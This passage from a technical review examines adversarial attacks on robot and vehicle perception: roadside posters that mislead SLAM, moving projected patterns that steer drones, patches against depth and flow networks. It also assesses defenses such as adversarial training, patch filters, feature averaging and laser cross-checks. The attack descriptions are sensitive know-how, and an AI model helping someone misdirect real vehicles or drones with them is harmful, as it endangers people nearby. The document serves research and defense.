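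On the real recordings, the patch added only about 7 centimeters of error on unseen paths. Nemcovsky and colleagues expect a larger patch to add more. In the simulation, shrinking the patch to 10% of the image reduced the error on unseen paths from 61% to 48%, and shrinking it to 7.5% reduced the error to 31%, not far above the 26% without an attack.

In a closed-loop test, the estimate steered the simulated drone over 45 meters. The error was 71% with the best patch and about 63% without one. Because the error was so large even without a patch, this test adds little evidence that the patch would send a drone off course.

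### Systems that track feature points

Many robots use visual SLAM (simultaneous localization and mapping), which builds a map while it estimates the camera's path. ORB-SLAM2 and ORB-SLAM3, two widely used systems, find corners in each frame, match them between frames by their surroundings, and discard matches that don't fit a single camera movement. They contain no neural network, but they can still confuse points that look alike.

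In *Adversary is on the Road*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) exploit this with roadside posters. A neural network hides many similar, high-contrast points in an ordinary advertisement. SLAM picks these points because they stand out from the background, then mismatches them because they resemble each other. The attacker tunes the poster to a location using footage from the same kind of vehicle. Posters made without this step changed the results only slightly.

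The team tested five SLAM systems on a car, on a small indoor robot and on public driving datasets, where they edited the posters into the images. Some of the results, as average position errors in meters:

| Test | SLAM system | Without posters | With posters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car on a rural road | ORB-SLAM3 | 13.92 | 25.40 |
| Robot in a corridor | ORB-SLAM3 | 1.52 | 7.02 |
| Robot in a shopping mall | ORB-SLAM3 | 2.19 | 4.77 |
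| KITTI, edited images | DynaSLAM | 3.25 | 23.20 |
| KITTI, edited images | ORB-SLAM3 | 3.37 | 14.50 |
| KITTI, edited images | pl-SVO | 17.62 | 23.21 |

The often-quoted error of 713% appears to come from the DynaSLAM row, where the error with posters is 7.13 times the error without them, an increase of 613%. The car's result is also less dramatic than it looks, because the system was already unusable for driving without an attack. It was off by almost 14 meters on test routes 20 to 80 meters long.

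The robot test provides stronger evidence. Without the attack, the robot drove straight down a 2-meter-wide corridor to its destination. With a 30-centimeter patch on a trash bin, SLAM estimated that the corridor curved, and the robot turned into the wall. This was a single demonstration, and the robot navigated by SLAM alone.

#### Learned feature detectors

Some newer systems find their points with a neural network. Gkeka, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on CNN-based SLAM Algorithms*, attacked GCN-SLAM, which combines a learned detector with the rest of ORB-SLAM2. They computed FGSM perturbations on an ordinary image classifier and relied on them to transfer to the detector, so the attack needs no access to it.

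The effect depended heavily on the scene. With a bound of 0.05 (about 13 gray levels), the system lost track of its position in 76% of the frames in one indoor recording, compared with none without the attack. In a recording of a desk with many objects, it never lost track even at a bound of 0.30, though its average error rose from 2 to 14 centimeters. The same perturbations also disrupted DXSLAM, another system with a learned detector, but even without them DXSLAM lost track in more than half of the frames in two of the four recordings.

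It is unclear how much of this effect is adversarial, because Gkeka and colleagues don't compare their perturbations with random noise of the same strength. They got nearly the same results with three different classifiers, which would also be expected if any strong noise that changes from frame to frame scatters the detected points. Chance also plays a part, since when they perturbed only the objects in one recording, the system lost track in 92% of frames at the weakest strength and in none at ten times that strength.

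### Patterns that move

A poster full of similar points produces conflicting matches, while a moving pattern can produce matches that agree with each other but are all wrong. For example, if everything in view slides downwards, the natural conclusion is that the camera is rising.

Attacks can also corrupt the movement estimates of drones that have no learned component. The survey *Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World* (2021) describes an attack on a drone that uses classical optical flow to hold its position. The attacker projects an image onto the ground and moves it. The movement registers as drift, so the controller flies the drone the opposite way to compensate, which lets the attacker steer it.

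Ebine, Nomoto and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the End-to-End Impact of False Localization Attacks…*, projected moving black-and-white patterns in front of a stationary camera running ORB-SLAM3. After 30 seconds, the estimated position had shifted by 124 to 252 meters, depending on the pattern, the lighting and the distance to the screen (0.8 to 1.3 meters). These figures probably reflect a wrong scale as well as a false movement. At the correct scale, a pattern on a nearby screen would have to slide past at more than 8 meters per second to imitate a 252-meter movement. A slower pattern could produce the same estimate if SLAM placed the scene farther away than it was.

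A checkerboard failed because the corner detector found no usable points in it, and ORB-SLAM3 did not start. The patterns that worked were irregular, which made them easy to match from frame to frame.

In a simulated flight, the pattern made the drone overestimate its height, so the controller sent it down. The drone started on the ground and, with a screen of 9 by 12 meters, ended up about 70 meters below it. The simulation evidently didn't include a solid ground, which a real drone at the planned height of 3 meters would soon have hit. In *DAP*, Zhang and Mori use a similar moving patch against feature-based visual odometry and report serious deviations, also in simulation.

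### What the rest of the system can correct

One of several ways SLAM systems limit ordinary errors is outlier rejection, usually with a method called RANSAC, which searches for the movement that fits the most matches and discards the rest. If 30 of 100 matches lie on a patch and imply different movements, the other 70 determine the result. But if 60 lie on a moving pattern and fit the same false movement, RANSAC discards the correct matches.

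The simulations by Ebine and colleagues partly fit this explanation. With their main pattern, the shift was 81 meters when the screen filled 54% of the view, but only about 13 meters at 46%, where SLAM lost track partway through. Another pattern still caused a shift of 93 meters at 46%, so a pattern does not have to fill half the view to cause a large shift. The number of matched points matters more than the area, and in a bare corridor a patch can supply most of those points. Chen and colleagues found that mismatches on their pattern survived RANSAC in a road test. When they added a module that detects suspicious textures and gives densely clustered points less weight, ORB-SLAM3's error in a parking garage fell from 13.30 to 7.02 meters.

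Loop closure corrects accumulated drift when the camera returns to a place it has seen before. The system recognizes the place and adjusts the estimated path so that its ends meet. This can't help before the camera returns, or on a route that never crosses itself. The system tested by Gkeka and colleagues had loop closure and a function for finding its position again after losing track, yet in the worst case it lost track in 96% of the frames. They did not test the system without these functions, so the results don't show how much error the functions prevented.

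Attacks can also target loop closure. Nemcovsky and colleagues cite a 2022 attack in which simple textured patches in several places made SLAM systems recognize a place they had not visited, distorting a correct path estimate into a false loop. *Adversarial Attacks and Detection in Visual Place Recognition for Safer Robot Navigation* (2025) studies attacks on this recognition step, but it digitally alters the features computed from the camera's current image rather than changing the scene.

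Inertial sensors measure rotation and acceleration without using the images. A gyroscope is accurate over a few seconds, so its readings should quickly reveal when a pose network reports a left turn as a right turn. Accelerometers are less useful for detecting a false change of position. A constant acceleration error of 0.05 m/s² produces a position error of ½ × 0.05 × 10² = 2.5 meters after 10 seconds and 90 meters after a minute. The system therefore uses the camera to correct the accelerometer, and a false movement that builds up slowly can look like an ordinary sensor error.

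Ebine and colleagues recommend adding inertial sensors or a laser scanner but did not test either against their attack. A direct test would run the same attack with and without the extra sensor. In *SLAM Adversarial Lab*, Hefny, Dantu and Ko (2026) provide software that could support such comparisons. It applies the same disturbance to different SLAM systems and searches for the severity at which each one fails. They tested seven systems under bad weather, camera faults and video transmission faults, but not under optimized attacks.

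## How much protection does adversarial training give?

Adversarial training attacks a network while it learns, so that it learns to give the right answer anyway. It puts a minimum over the weights in front of the attacker's maximum:

minimize over θ: E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The symbols are the same as in the attacker's problem, and E averages over the training images. Each training step first searches for a harmful perturbation δ, for example with PGD, and then adjusts the weights θ to lower the loss on the attacked image. The search must be repeated at every step because the weights change, so using ten attack steps per image makes training take roughly ten times as much compute. The network learns to resist only the perturbations in S that the search finds.

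Researchers developed adversarial training for classifiers, and its goal changes for depth and flow. A classifier makes no error if it keeps the correct label under every allowed perturbation. But almost any change to the image shifts a depth estimate slightly, so training can only make the errors smaller. The loss is also an average over pixels, so it can be small even when the error on one pedestrian is large.

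Second, the correct output y is often missing. Laser scanners measure depth at only some pixels, and self-supervised models learn without any measurements. An attacker can easily use the network's prediction on the clean input instead, as Ranjan and colleagues did for optical flow.

Third, the clean prediction works less well as a substitute for ground truth in training. Suppose a network predicts 23 meters for a car that is 20 meters away. If that clean prediction serves as the label (a pseudo-label), perfect training produces a network that predicts 23 meters with or without an attack. Its error relative to the clean prediction is zero, but its estimate is still 3 meters off.

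### Two views instead of a label

Cheng, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Self-supervised Adversarial Training of Monocular Depth Estimation against Physical-World Attacks*, extended a method that several of them had introduced a year earlier in *Adversarial Training of Self-supervised Monocular Depth Estimation against Physical-World Attacks*. The method uses the same reconstruction task that self-supervised models already learn from, so it needs no measured depth.

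For each training example, the program

- takes a stereo pair of street images from KITTI and a photograph of the rear of a car
- treats the photograph as a flat board of the car's real size, 5 to 10 meters away and turned by up to 30 degrees, and calculates where it appears in each of the two images
- perturbs the car in the first image so that it looks farther away
- runs the depth network on the perturbed image
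- uses the resulting depth to rebuild the clean first image from the colors of the second, and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference.

Only the depth network receives the perturbed image. The two images being compared are unperturbed, so a difference between them comes from wrong depth. For example, KITTI's two cameras are 0.54 meters apart, so with a focal length of 700 pixels, a car 7 meters away shifts by 700 × 0.54 / 7 = 54 pixels between the views. If the attack makes the network place the car at 24 meters, the program uses a shift of only 16 pixels and copies the wrong colors.

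The second view also contains information that a pseudo-label lacks. The program positions the car in that view according to its true distance, so the network can lower the loss by correcting its mistakes about that distance. When Cheng and colleagues deliberately used half the real distance between the cameras, the car's outline in the depth map became blurred.

### Few pixels, large changes

Earlier adversarial training mostly limited how much each color value may change, which doesn't fit a printed patch. Cheng and colleagues therefore limit how many pixels may change (an L0 bound), in this case to one tenth of the pixels, and don't limit the size of each change.

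Counting pixels gives no useful gradient, because a pixel either counts or doesn't. They use a smooth substitute. Each pixel gets two adjustable numbers, p for brightening and n for darkening:

δ = m · [clip(p, 0, 1) − clip(n, 0, 1)]

penalty = ½ [tanh(p/γ) + 1] + ½ [tanh(n/γ) + 1], summed over the pixels

Here m is the largest possible change and γ is a scaling factor. If p is well below zero, the pixel gets no brighter and the penalty is close to 0. If p is well above zero, the penalty is close to ½ · 2 = 1 and barely rises as p increases. A large change therefore adds about as much penalty as a moderate one, so the search changes a few pixels a lot. The rest of the objective is the average squared inverse depth, as in the 2022 patch attack.

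### Results on Monodepth2

Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned Monodepth2 and DepthHints for three passes through KITTI, which took about 10 hours on one GPU. They compared their method with two baselines. The supervised baseline uses the original network's predictions on clean images as pseudo-labels, and the contrastive one trains the encoder to produce similar features for the clean and the attacked image. They also trained each version on PGD perturbations, which change every pixel of the object by a limited amount.

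The table gives Monodepth2's average error in meters for a car 5 to 30 meters away in 100 street scenes. Each column heading names the training method and the perturbations it used.

| Attack on the car | Original | Reconstruction, L0 | Pseudo-labels, L0 | Contrastive, L0 | Reconstruction, PGD | Pseudo-labels, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth of the pixels | 6.08 | 0.25 | 0.94 | 1.75 | 0.82 | 1.18 |
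| One third of the pixels | 9.99 | 0.52 | 2.08 | 2.65 | 4.32 | 4.09 |
| All pixels, bound 0.1 | 11.68 | 1.53 | 2.53 | 12.74 | 1.38 | 1.64 |
| All pixels, bound 0.2 | 17.10 | 3.46 | 6.14 | 20.14 | 3.81 | 5.04 |
| Patch on one tenth of the car | 2.71 | 0.39 | 1.35 | 6.40 | 0.40 | 0.84 |

Adversarial training with reconstruction cut the error from 6.08 to 0.25 meters, which both papers compare with 1.18 meters for the supervised baseline. But that baseline was trained on PGD perturbations, while the test used L0 perturbations. Supervised training on L0 perturbations gave an error of 0.94 meters with pseudo-labels and 0.75 meters with ground-truth depth. The error with reconstruction is still about a third of the lowest of these. Ground truth helped supervised training only a little, so mistakes in the pseudo-labels can't be the main reason it does worse. Cheng and colleagues suggest that reconstruction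 works better because it keeps the training procedure the network was designed for.

The network trained on L0 perturbations resisted PGD perturbations, which change all pixels, about as well as the network trained on PGD, and slightly better at the larger bound. Training on PGD perturbations protected less well against L0 perturbations, leaving an error of more than 4 meters when the attack changed a third of the pixels without a limit on size. Training on L0 perturbations had no clear advantage against the patch. The two reconstruction-trained networks were about equal, and with pseudo-labels the PGD-trained network had an error of 0.84 meters, compared with 1.35 meters for the L0-trained one.

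Cheng and colleagues write that all the adversarially trained networks resist every attack better than the original. But in their own results, the patch caused an error of 6.40 meters in the contrastive version trained on L0 perturbations, more than twice the original network's 2.71 meters.

Reconstruction training reduced accuracy on unattacked images only slightly. On the standard KITTI test, it raised Monodepth2's average absolute error from 2.13 to 2.16 meters and its RMSE from 4.63 to 4.82. For DepthHints, both measures rose by about 5%. Contrastive training raised the absolute error by more than a meter on both networks. Training Monodepth2 from scratch on attacked images gave more protection than fine-tuning but increased the absolute error to 2.47 meters.

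The pasted car accounts for part of the protection. When Cheng and colleagues left it out and perturbed the street images directly, changing one tenth of the pixels caused an error of 0.82 meters instead of 0.25. Training with the car 5 to 10 meters away worked best, even for tests at up to 30 meters, probably because a distant car has too few pixels for a strong attack. The method also reduced the error from 2.68 to 0.30 meters on ManyDepth and from 3.87 to 0.16 on indoor scenes.

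### A car the network has trained on

The 0.25-meter figure is for the same black SUV that the program had pasted into the training images. Other objects are a harder test, because a network might learn what that one car looks like under attack. Cheng and colleagues changed one tenth of the pixels of four objects that the network had not trained on.

| Object | Original, error in meters | Hardened, error in meters | Hardened, pixels within a factor of 1.25 |
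|---|---|---|---|
| Black SUV (used in training) | 6.08 | 0.25 | 99% |
| Blue sedan | 4.26 | 0.65 | 91% |
| White sedan | 4.26 | 1.41 | 78% |
| Gray SUV | 6.38 | 1.57 | 89% |
| Traffic barrier | 4.48 | 1.62 | 54% |

The average error for the four new objects is 1.3 meters, about five times the headline figure. Training still removed nearly three quarters of the original error, which means much of the protection extends to new objects. It is weakest for the traffic barrier, which looks least like a car. Training on many different objects might narrow the gap.

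### Did the attacks try hard enough?

An adaptive attack on an adversarially trained model is a white-box attack optimized against the hardened weights, because adversarial training, unlike some defenses, adds no filter or detector for the attack to get past. The errors in the tables above come from such attacks, which is a strength of the study.

Two details suggest that these attacks missed some of the remaining weaknesses. The PGD attacks took ten steps, the same as in training, whereas the shape-varying patches of Zhao and colleagues took 10,000. Also, an attacker with a network's weights should do at least as well as one without them, but perturbations made for the supervised baseline caused an error of 0.29 meters when transferred to the reconstruction-trained network, slightly more than the 0.25 meters from perturbations made for that network itself.

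A hardened network can produce this pattern if its gradients have become misleading, so that a search that follows them misses stronger attacks. A less worrying explanation is that any disturbance of a tenth of the car may shift the estimate by about a quarter of a meter, since blurring alone shifted it by 0.19 meters. The error also grew steadily as the bounds got looser, as expected if the gradients still guide the search correctly. The difference of 4 centimeters is too small to show which explanation is right.

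Cheng and colleagues also tried APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. With a bound of 0.1, APGD caused an error of 0.93 meters in the hardened network, compared with 1.53 meters for ordinary PGD. APGD normally finds stronger perturbations than PGD, so its search probably worked less well on this task, and the lower error adds little evidence that the network is robust.

Their only attack that searches by querying the network used 5,000 queries. It caused an error of 0.42 meters on the hardened network and only 0.92 on the original, so it was too weak to test the hardening much. *BadPart* (2024), a black-box patch attack that Cheng also worked on, did far more damage with more queries. Against the unprotected Monodepth2, its patch caused an average error of 2.0 meters after 5,000 queries, 12.3 after 30,000 and almost 90 with a limit of a million. These errors cover only the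 pixels under the patch, so they don't compare directly with the errors for a whole car, but they show that 5,000 queries are too few for a strong test.

*BadPart* searches one small square of the patch at a time. It adds about 20 random patterns to the square, records how much each raises the error, and uses their weighted average to estimate the gradient. It more often picks squares where the current patch already causes large errors. An attack of this kind doesn't follow the network's own gradients, so it would be a good way to check whether the hardened network's gradients mislead white-box attacks.

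The training perturbations also always make the object seem farther away. Cheng and colleagues do not describe a separate test of attacks that make it seem closer, which could cause a vehicle to brake unnecessarily.

### What the error leaves out

Cheng and colleagues calculate the error under attack by comparing the hardened network's estimate with its own estimate for the same scene without the attack. A network that always placed the car at 12 meters would therefore have zero error, wherever the car actually was. They acknowledge that training without true depth could lead a network to estimates that are robust but wrong.

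The KITTI test partly rules this out, since overall accuracy barely changed. But the test averages over whole images, which mostly show road, buildings and trees. Neither measure shows how well the hardened network estimates the distance of an unaltered car. This would have been easy to check directly, because the program sets each car's position.

In the only outside test, Zhao and colleagues attacked the hardened network with their shape-varying patches. They found that the attack was weaker than on the original network, but that the hardened network made considerable errors on clean images. They show both results in pictures, without error values, and don't say whether they optimized a new patch against the hardened network. If they reused a patch made for the original network, a stronger attack is probably possible.

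The clean errors in those pictures are hard to reconcile with an increase of only a few centimeters on KITTI. The hardened network may estimate depth poorly on the pasted car but well on the rest of the scene, which the KITTI average would not show. Zhao and colleagues may also have used image sizes or settings that differ from those in training, and a fine-tuned network can be sensitive to such changes. Measuring the error on clean cars at known distances would settle the question.

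### The drive with a printed patch

For the physical test, Cheng and colleagues repeated the drives from the 2022 study, with a printed patch on the back of a moving car. The original Monodepth2 produced a hole in the depth map where the patch was, and the hardened network filled it in. They show this in pictures and a video but report no error measurements.

Both networks processed the same recordings. The patch clearly works on the original network, but nothing indicates that anyone optimized it against the hardened one. The drive therefore shows protection against an attacker who doesn't know about the defense. Cheng and colleagues argue that attacks are usually stronger in edited images than on the road, so the digital results should carry over. This is reasonable for patches but doesn't extend to other kinds of disturbance, some of which they explicitly exclude, such as a drop of water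 on the lens. The training also didn't include a simulated laser beam, which caused an error of 0.51 meters before hardening and 0.49 after, though this attack was weak even against the original network.

### Random disturbances or optimized ones?

Searching for the worst perturbation at every training step takes a lot of computation. Training on random disturbances avoids this search, but the evidence on whether it gives enough protection is mixed. Training on random snow made RAFT much more stable under optimized snow. However, when He and colleagues fine-tuned a depth network on random lens scratches, newly optimized scratches caused about as much error as before.

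One possible reason is that random snow already disturbed RAFT considerably, while random scratches did little harm to the depth network and so gave it less to learn from. An inner search avoids this problem by looking for the perturbations that harm the current network most.

### Optical flow

Schrodi and colleagues trained flow networks on faint perturbations of the whole image, which had defeated even the networks that resist patch attacks. They fine-tuned RAFT, PWC-Net and Robust FlowNetC on 194 KITTI image pairs for 30,000 steps, once for each of four bounds on perturbation size. Each step used a clean pair and the same pair with an I-FGSM perturbation, recomputed for the current weights.

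All three networks became more robust to new perturbations on other KITTI images. A looser bound in training gave more protection but reduced accuracy more. The table gives RAFT's end-point error on clean images, which was 5.47 pixels before adversarial training.

| Bound in training | Gray levels | Clean error in pixels | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.5 | 5.96 | 9% |
| 0.005 | 1.3 | 7.13 | 30% |
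| 0.01 | 2.6 | 8.96 | 64% |
| 0.02 | 5.1 | 10.15 | 86% |

Schrodi and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy from adversarial training as small for RAFT and PWC-Net and significant for Robust FlowNetC. For RAFT, that description is fair only at the tightest bound. Training with a bound of 0.002 gave no significant protection against perturbations of 0.02, so users can't rely on training with a small bound to protect against stronger attacks. An earlier study had found that such training did protect stereo networks against these larger perturbations.

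Adversarial training may reduce accuracy more than the table suggests. Fine-tuning on clean KITTI images normally makes a flow network more accurate on KITTI, as *Towards Dependable Optical Flow* showed in tests of 14 models. The right comparison is therefore with a RAFT fine-tuned on the same 194 pairs without attacks, which would probably have an error below 5.47. However, the training varied the images only by attacking them and went through the small set about 150 times, so some of the lost accuracy may come from overfitting. A larger and more varied training set might reduce it.

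The test attacks were white-box attacks on the hardened networks, so they were adaptive in the same sense as those on depth. The only one the networks had not been trained on was MI-FGSM, which adds momentum to I-FGSM. Schrodi and colleagues were surprised that the hardened networks withstood it, but it produces the same kind of faint perturbation under the same bounds. They report no tests of these networks with patches or with an L2 bound like PCFA's, which permits large changes to a few pixels. The depth results give some reason for caution, since training on limited changes to every pixel protected Monodepth2 poorly against large changes to a third of them.

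A flow network may not need adversarial training to resist patch attacks. Robust FlowNetC became resistant through a larger receptive field and better ordinary training, and its error on unattacked images also fell. Depth networks have no equivalent remedy so far, because they work from a single image and have no second frame to check a match against.

### Large pretrained models

The networks in these experiments are small by current standards. Adversarial training of Monodepth2 takes ten hours on one GPU, but a foundation model has a far larger encoder and has trained on millions of images. Repeating even part of that training with an attack at every step would take many times as much computation, and fine-tuning on a small dataset such as KITTI could make the model worse on unfamiliar scenes.

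Sharing an encoder also makes adversarial training harder to apply. *Dithering Defense* (2026) gives the example of PaliGemma, a vision-language model built on a frozen image encoder. Adversarial training would change the encoder's features, and the rest of the model was trained on the old ones, so the developers would have to retrain the whole system. Similarly, the flow method WAFT relies on the frozen encoder of Depth Anything V2, and hardening that encoder would require retraining the flow network.

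## Can a system detect an attack, remove it or check the estimate against other evidence?

Retraining a large shared encoder takes a lot of computation, so many proposed defenses leave its weights unchanged. They clean up the image first, average several predictions, or compare the result with other evidence. An attacker who knows about such a defense can optimize against it, so good results against ordinary attacks are weak evidence that it will stop that attacker.

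### Finding and removing the patch

Adversarial patches tend to be full of sharp color changes, and two published defenses look for these. Naseer, Khan and Porikli (2019) developed local gradient smoothing (LGS) for image classifiers. Anand and colleagues (2020) developed inpainting with Laplacian prior (ILP) for networks that recognize human actions from optical flow. As Scheurer and colleagues describe them, both methods

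- measure how sharply the colors change at each pixel, using first derivatives in LGS and second derivatives in ILP
- rescale the values so that the sharpest change in the image is 1 and the weakest is 0
- divide the image into overlapping blocks of 16 by 16 pixels and mark every pixel in any block whose total exceeds a threshold
- replace the marked pixels.

LGS multiplies the color of each marked pixel by

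1 − clip(15 · G, 0, 1)

where G is the rescaled value, so any marked pixel with G above 1/15 turns black. ILP first unmarks pixels whose own value is low, then fills in the rest with colors from the edge of the marked region.

Earlier tests used patches optimized without knowledge of the defense, whereas Scheurer and colleagues optimized theirs against it. The thresholds in LGS and ILP give no useful gradient, so the attack runs the defense normally but computes gradients as if the thresholding let everything through. Pixels that the defense blackens or fills in still give no gradient. The loss therefore also penalizes sharp changes inside the patch, which favors smooth patterns that the defense does not detect.

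The table gives KITTI results in pixels. Each cell lists the values without a defense, with LGS and with ILP, except in the last column, which lists only LGS and ILP. The clean error is measured against the true flow. The other columns show how much a patch changed the network's prediction in the area outside the patch, relative to its prediction for the clean frames with the same defense.

| Network | Clean error | Change from an ordinary patch | Change from an adaptive patch |
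|---|---|---|---|
| FlowNetC | 15.42 / 16.70 / 16.46 | 73.74 / 3.75 / 4.66 | 23.36 / 55.26 |
| Robust FlowNetC | 11.10 / 13.13 / 12.77 | 1.78 / 2.97 / 3.11 | 3.27 / 3.25 |
| SpyNet | 24.03 / 25.15 / 24.74 | 1.48 / 3.97 / 3.34 | 4.05 / 3.36 |
| PWC-Net | 13.26 / 14.61 / 14.52 | 2.17 / 3.34 / 3.29 | 4.13 / 4.25 |
| RAFT | 0.63 / 1.42 / 1.36 | 0.33 / 1.45 / 1.43 | 1.46 / 1.49 |
| GMA | 0.61 / 1.55 / 1.39 | 0.56 / 1.31 / 0.99 | 1.60 / 1.51 |
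| FlowFormer | 0.62 / 1.42 / 1.30 | 0.57 / 1.30 / 1.41 | 1.67 / 1.81 |

Of the seven networks, only FlowNetC benefited from the two defenses, LGS and ILP. Both removed most of the effect of an ordinary patch on FlowNetC, but an adaptive patch restored about a third of that effect against LGS and three quarters against ILP. The other six networks did better without a defense, even against patches designed for undefended networks.

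LGS and ILP remove edges and texture all over a clean frame. Flow networks need these sharp color changes for matching, so the filters more than double the error of the three most accurate networks.

A patch can even reduce this damage. In one example, RAFT estimated a car's motion badly on a filtered frame without a patch, and much better on the same frame with one. This is likely due to the rescaling step, because if the patch contains the sharpest changes in the image, everything else looks smoother by comparison and the filter doesn't change it. Scheurer and colleagues checked this kind of effect with a hand-made checkerboard. It moved RAFT's prediction by only 0.19 pixels without a defense but by 1.45 pixels with LGS, about as much as the adaptive patch did.

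The changes in the table therefore overstate the harm that patches do to the defended networks, since some of the change is an improvement. The case against the filters is still strong, because undefended RAFT should have an error of at most about 0.63 + 0.33 = 0.96 pixels outside an ordinary patch, which is less than its error with LGS and no attack. Retraining the networks on filtered frames might reduce the error that the filters add.

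### Filters and masks for depth

Guesmi and colleagues tested three simple filters against their APARATE patch. The table gives the average change in predicted depth for nearby objects, in normalized disparity, where 1 is the nearest point in the image and 0 the farthest. Without a filter, the average change in their main experiments was 0.53 to 0.55.

| Filter | Change with the patch | Change from the filter alone |
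|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression, quality 90 to 30 | 0.15 to 0.23 | about 0.001 |
| Median blur | 0.12 to 0.15 | 0.06 to 0.09 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.20 to 0.24 | 0.01 to 0.09 |

All three filters seem to remove more than half of the effect. Guesmi and colleagues equate the remaining disparity error of about 0.2 with more than 5 meters, but the error in meters depends on how far away the object is. If the nearest point in a scene is 5 meters away and the farthest is 100, a drop of 0.2 in disparity moves a car's estimated distance from 10 meters to about 16, or from 20 meters to more than 80.

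Median blur leaves the smallest change, but the blur itself causes much of it. JPEG compression causes almost no change of its own, so it is the better choice here. However, the patch was not optimized against any of these filters. Its optimization already simulates noise and brightness changes, and an attacker could add compression and blur. Filters designed for a particular disturbance can also be inadequate, as flare removal was at night against scratched lenses.

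Hu and Okatani proposed a more selective filter, in which a second network passes on only the pixels that matter most for depth. The filter reduced the error when an attack targeted the depth network alone, but gave almost no protection when the attack targeted both networks.

### Averaging over small shifts

*Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* tries to weaken a perturbation without blurring the image. The program shifts the image by a few pixels in every direction, runs the encoder on each shifted copy, moves the resulting features back into place and averages them:

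average features = (1/N) Σ Aᵢ φ(gᵢ(x))

Here gᵢ is a shift, φ the encoder and Aᵢ the step that realigns the features. With shifts of up to 3 pixels in each direction, N is 7 × 7 = 49.

The scene's features should agree across shifts after realignment. A faint perturbation is tuned to the exact position of the pixels on the encoder's grid, so its effect should change with each shift, and averaging should partly cancel the errors. If the errors were unrelated, averaging 49 of them would reduce their typical size by a factor of √49 = 7.

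The measured benefit is much smaller. The next table gives results for two depth models with DINOv2 encoders, tested on indoor images under a 10-step PGD attack with a bound of 8 gray levels. Squared relative error gives large errors extra weight.

| Encoder and measure | Clean | Attacked | Attacked, with averaging | Damage undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, RMSE | 0.396 | 0.645 | 0.564 | 33% |
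| Base, relative error | 0.100 | 0.168 | 0.155 | 19% |
| Base, squared relative error | 0.061 | 0.383 | 0.163 | 68% |
| Large, RMSE | 0.373 | 0.588 | 0.573 | 7% |
| Large, relative error | 0.093 | 0.163 | 0.159 | 6% |
| Large, squared relative error | 0.054 | 0.236 | 0.150 | 47% |

The headline figure of 68.3% is the best of these results. Averaging removes some of the largest errors but leaves most of the typical error, especially for the larger encoder.

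For optical flow, the team applied the method to RAFT's feature encoder, which avoids repeating the computationally intensive matching step. It undid up to 29.2% of the damage from faint perturbations, and averaging features worked better than averaging finished flow fields. In simulated weather, it undid 7.5% of the damage from snow and 3.7% from rain. The method probably helps little against printed patches, because attackers already optimize the patches to survive much larger shifts.

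The main text reports adaptive attacks only for image classification. An adversarially trained classifier was right on 48.2% of attacked images without averaging and 56.1% with it. When the attacker took every shift into account, accuracy with averaging fell to 53.6%, so some protection remained. The adaptive attack needed 10.6 gigabytes of memory per image instead of 0.35. The team considers this impractical on standard hardware, but a data-center graphics card has enough memory for it.

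With 49 shifts, the method added 0.06 seconds per image on an old graphics card, or about two video frames.

### Does the estimate fit the motion?

A system can also check whether its depth estimates are physically plausible from one frame to the next. A car at 7 meters can't be at 24 meters a thirtieth of a second later, so a limit on speed would reject that jump. But this check would miss a patch that is visible from the start, because it causes no jump, and an error that grows slowly enough to look like ordinary movement.

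Optical flow and the vehicle's own speed provide a stronger check. If the camera moves straight ahead, a stationary point moves outward in the image by

u = x · T / (Z − T)

where x is the point's distance in pixels from the spot the camera is heading towards, T is the distance traveled and Z is the point's distance from the camera at the start. At 10 meters per second and 30 frames per second, T is 0.33 meters. For a point 20 meters away with x = 100, the flow should be 1.7 pixels. If the depth network puts the point at 40 meters, the expected flow is 0.8 pixels. The gap of less than one pixel is too small to be reliable, because ordinary flow errors are often as large. Over ten frames, the expected shifts are 20 and 9 pixels, which are easy to tell apart, but the check then takes a third of a second.

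In principle, this check could detect an extra lens over the whole camera. The lens changes x and u by the same factor, so the distance calculated from the flow stays correct while the depth network's estimate changes.

The formula assumes that the object is stationary, but the vehicle ahead is usually moving. The check also needs a flow estimate that the attack hasn't corrupted. The depth and flow estimates may fail together, since researchers have misled both a depth network and a flow network with a single patch, and WAFT computes flow with the encoder of a depth model.

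### Correcting distance with a laser scanner

A separate sensor avoids the problem of shared networks. RACF, the framework that Tsai and colleagues tested on a small car, compares a depth camera with a laser scanner. At each time step, its correction algorithm

- passes recent distance measurements to Chronos-2, a pretrained forecasting model, to predict how the distance should continue
- calculates a corrected distance from the forecast and the latest measurement, using a small network with 921 trainable parameters
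- measures the disagreement r between the camera and the laser scanner
- combines the camera's distance with the corrected one.

The output is

(1 − w) · camera distance + w · corrected distance

w = clip( (r − a) / (b − a), 0, 1 )^γ

where a and b are the limits at which correction starts and becomes complete. With made-up limits of 0.1 and 0.5 meters and γ = 1, a disagreement of 0.3 meters gives both distances equal weight. Below the lower limit, the camera's measurement passes through unchanged. An attacker can still exploit that margin, but only for small errors, as long as the laser scanner is right.

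RACF uses the laser scanner only to decide when to correct the camera signal, not to supply the correct distance. The small car's scanner returned few points, and its readings differed from the clean camera signal by an RMSE of 0.600 under the test conditions. Under strong artificial corruption of the camera signal, RACF's RMSE was 0.323, compared with 0.450 for a Kalman filter and 0.503 for Chronos-2 alone. The reported RMSE reduction of up to 35% is relative to Chronos-2, not to the uncorrected signal.

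In the driving test with a hidden stop sign, the correction raised the number of correct stops under attack from 5 to 24 out of 30. The average braking delay in successful stops fell from 2.65 to 0.19 seconds, close to the 0.16 seconds without an attack. Most of the remaining failures came from the three-second attacks, which lasted longer than the forecast could cover. The exact rates are uncertain because the paper describes ten runs with two stops each, which would make 20 stops per condition, not 30.

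The test shows that forecasting can bridge a short gap in detection. Because the patch attacked sign detection and the car measured depth with a depth camera, the test does not show how RACF would handle a steady false depth from a monocular network. The disagreement signal should help against such an error, but the forecast would be based on past depth values that were already false.

### Is a second camera enough?

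Stereo depth comes from matching two views, so an attack on monocular cues shouldn't automatically work on it. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* gives a simulated example in which a vehicle texture made for monocular networks failed to hide the vehicle from a stereo network. A second camera protects against some existing attacks, but attackers can also design patterns for stereo.

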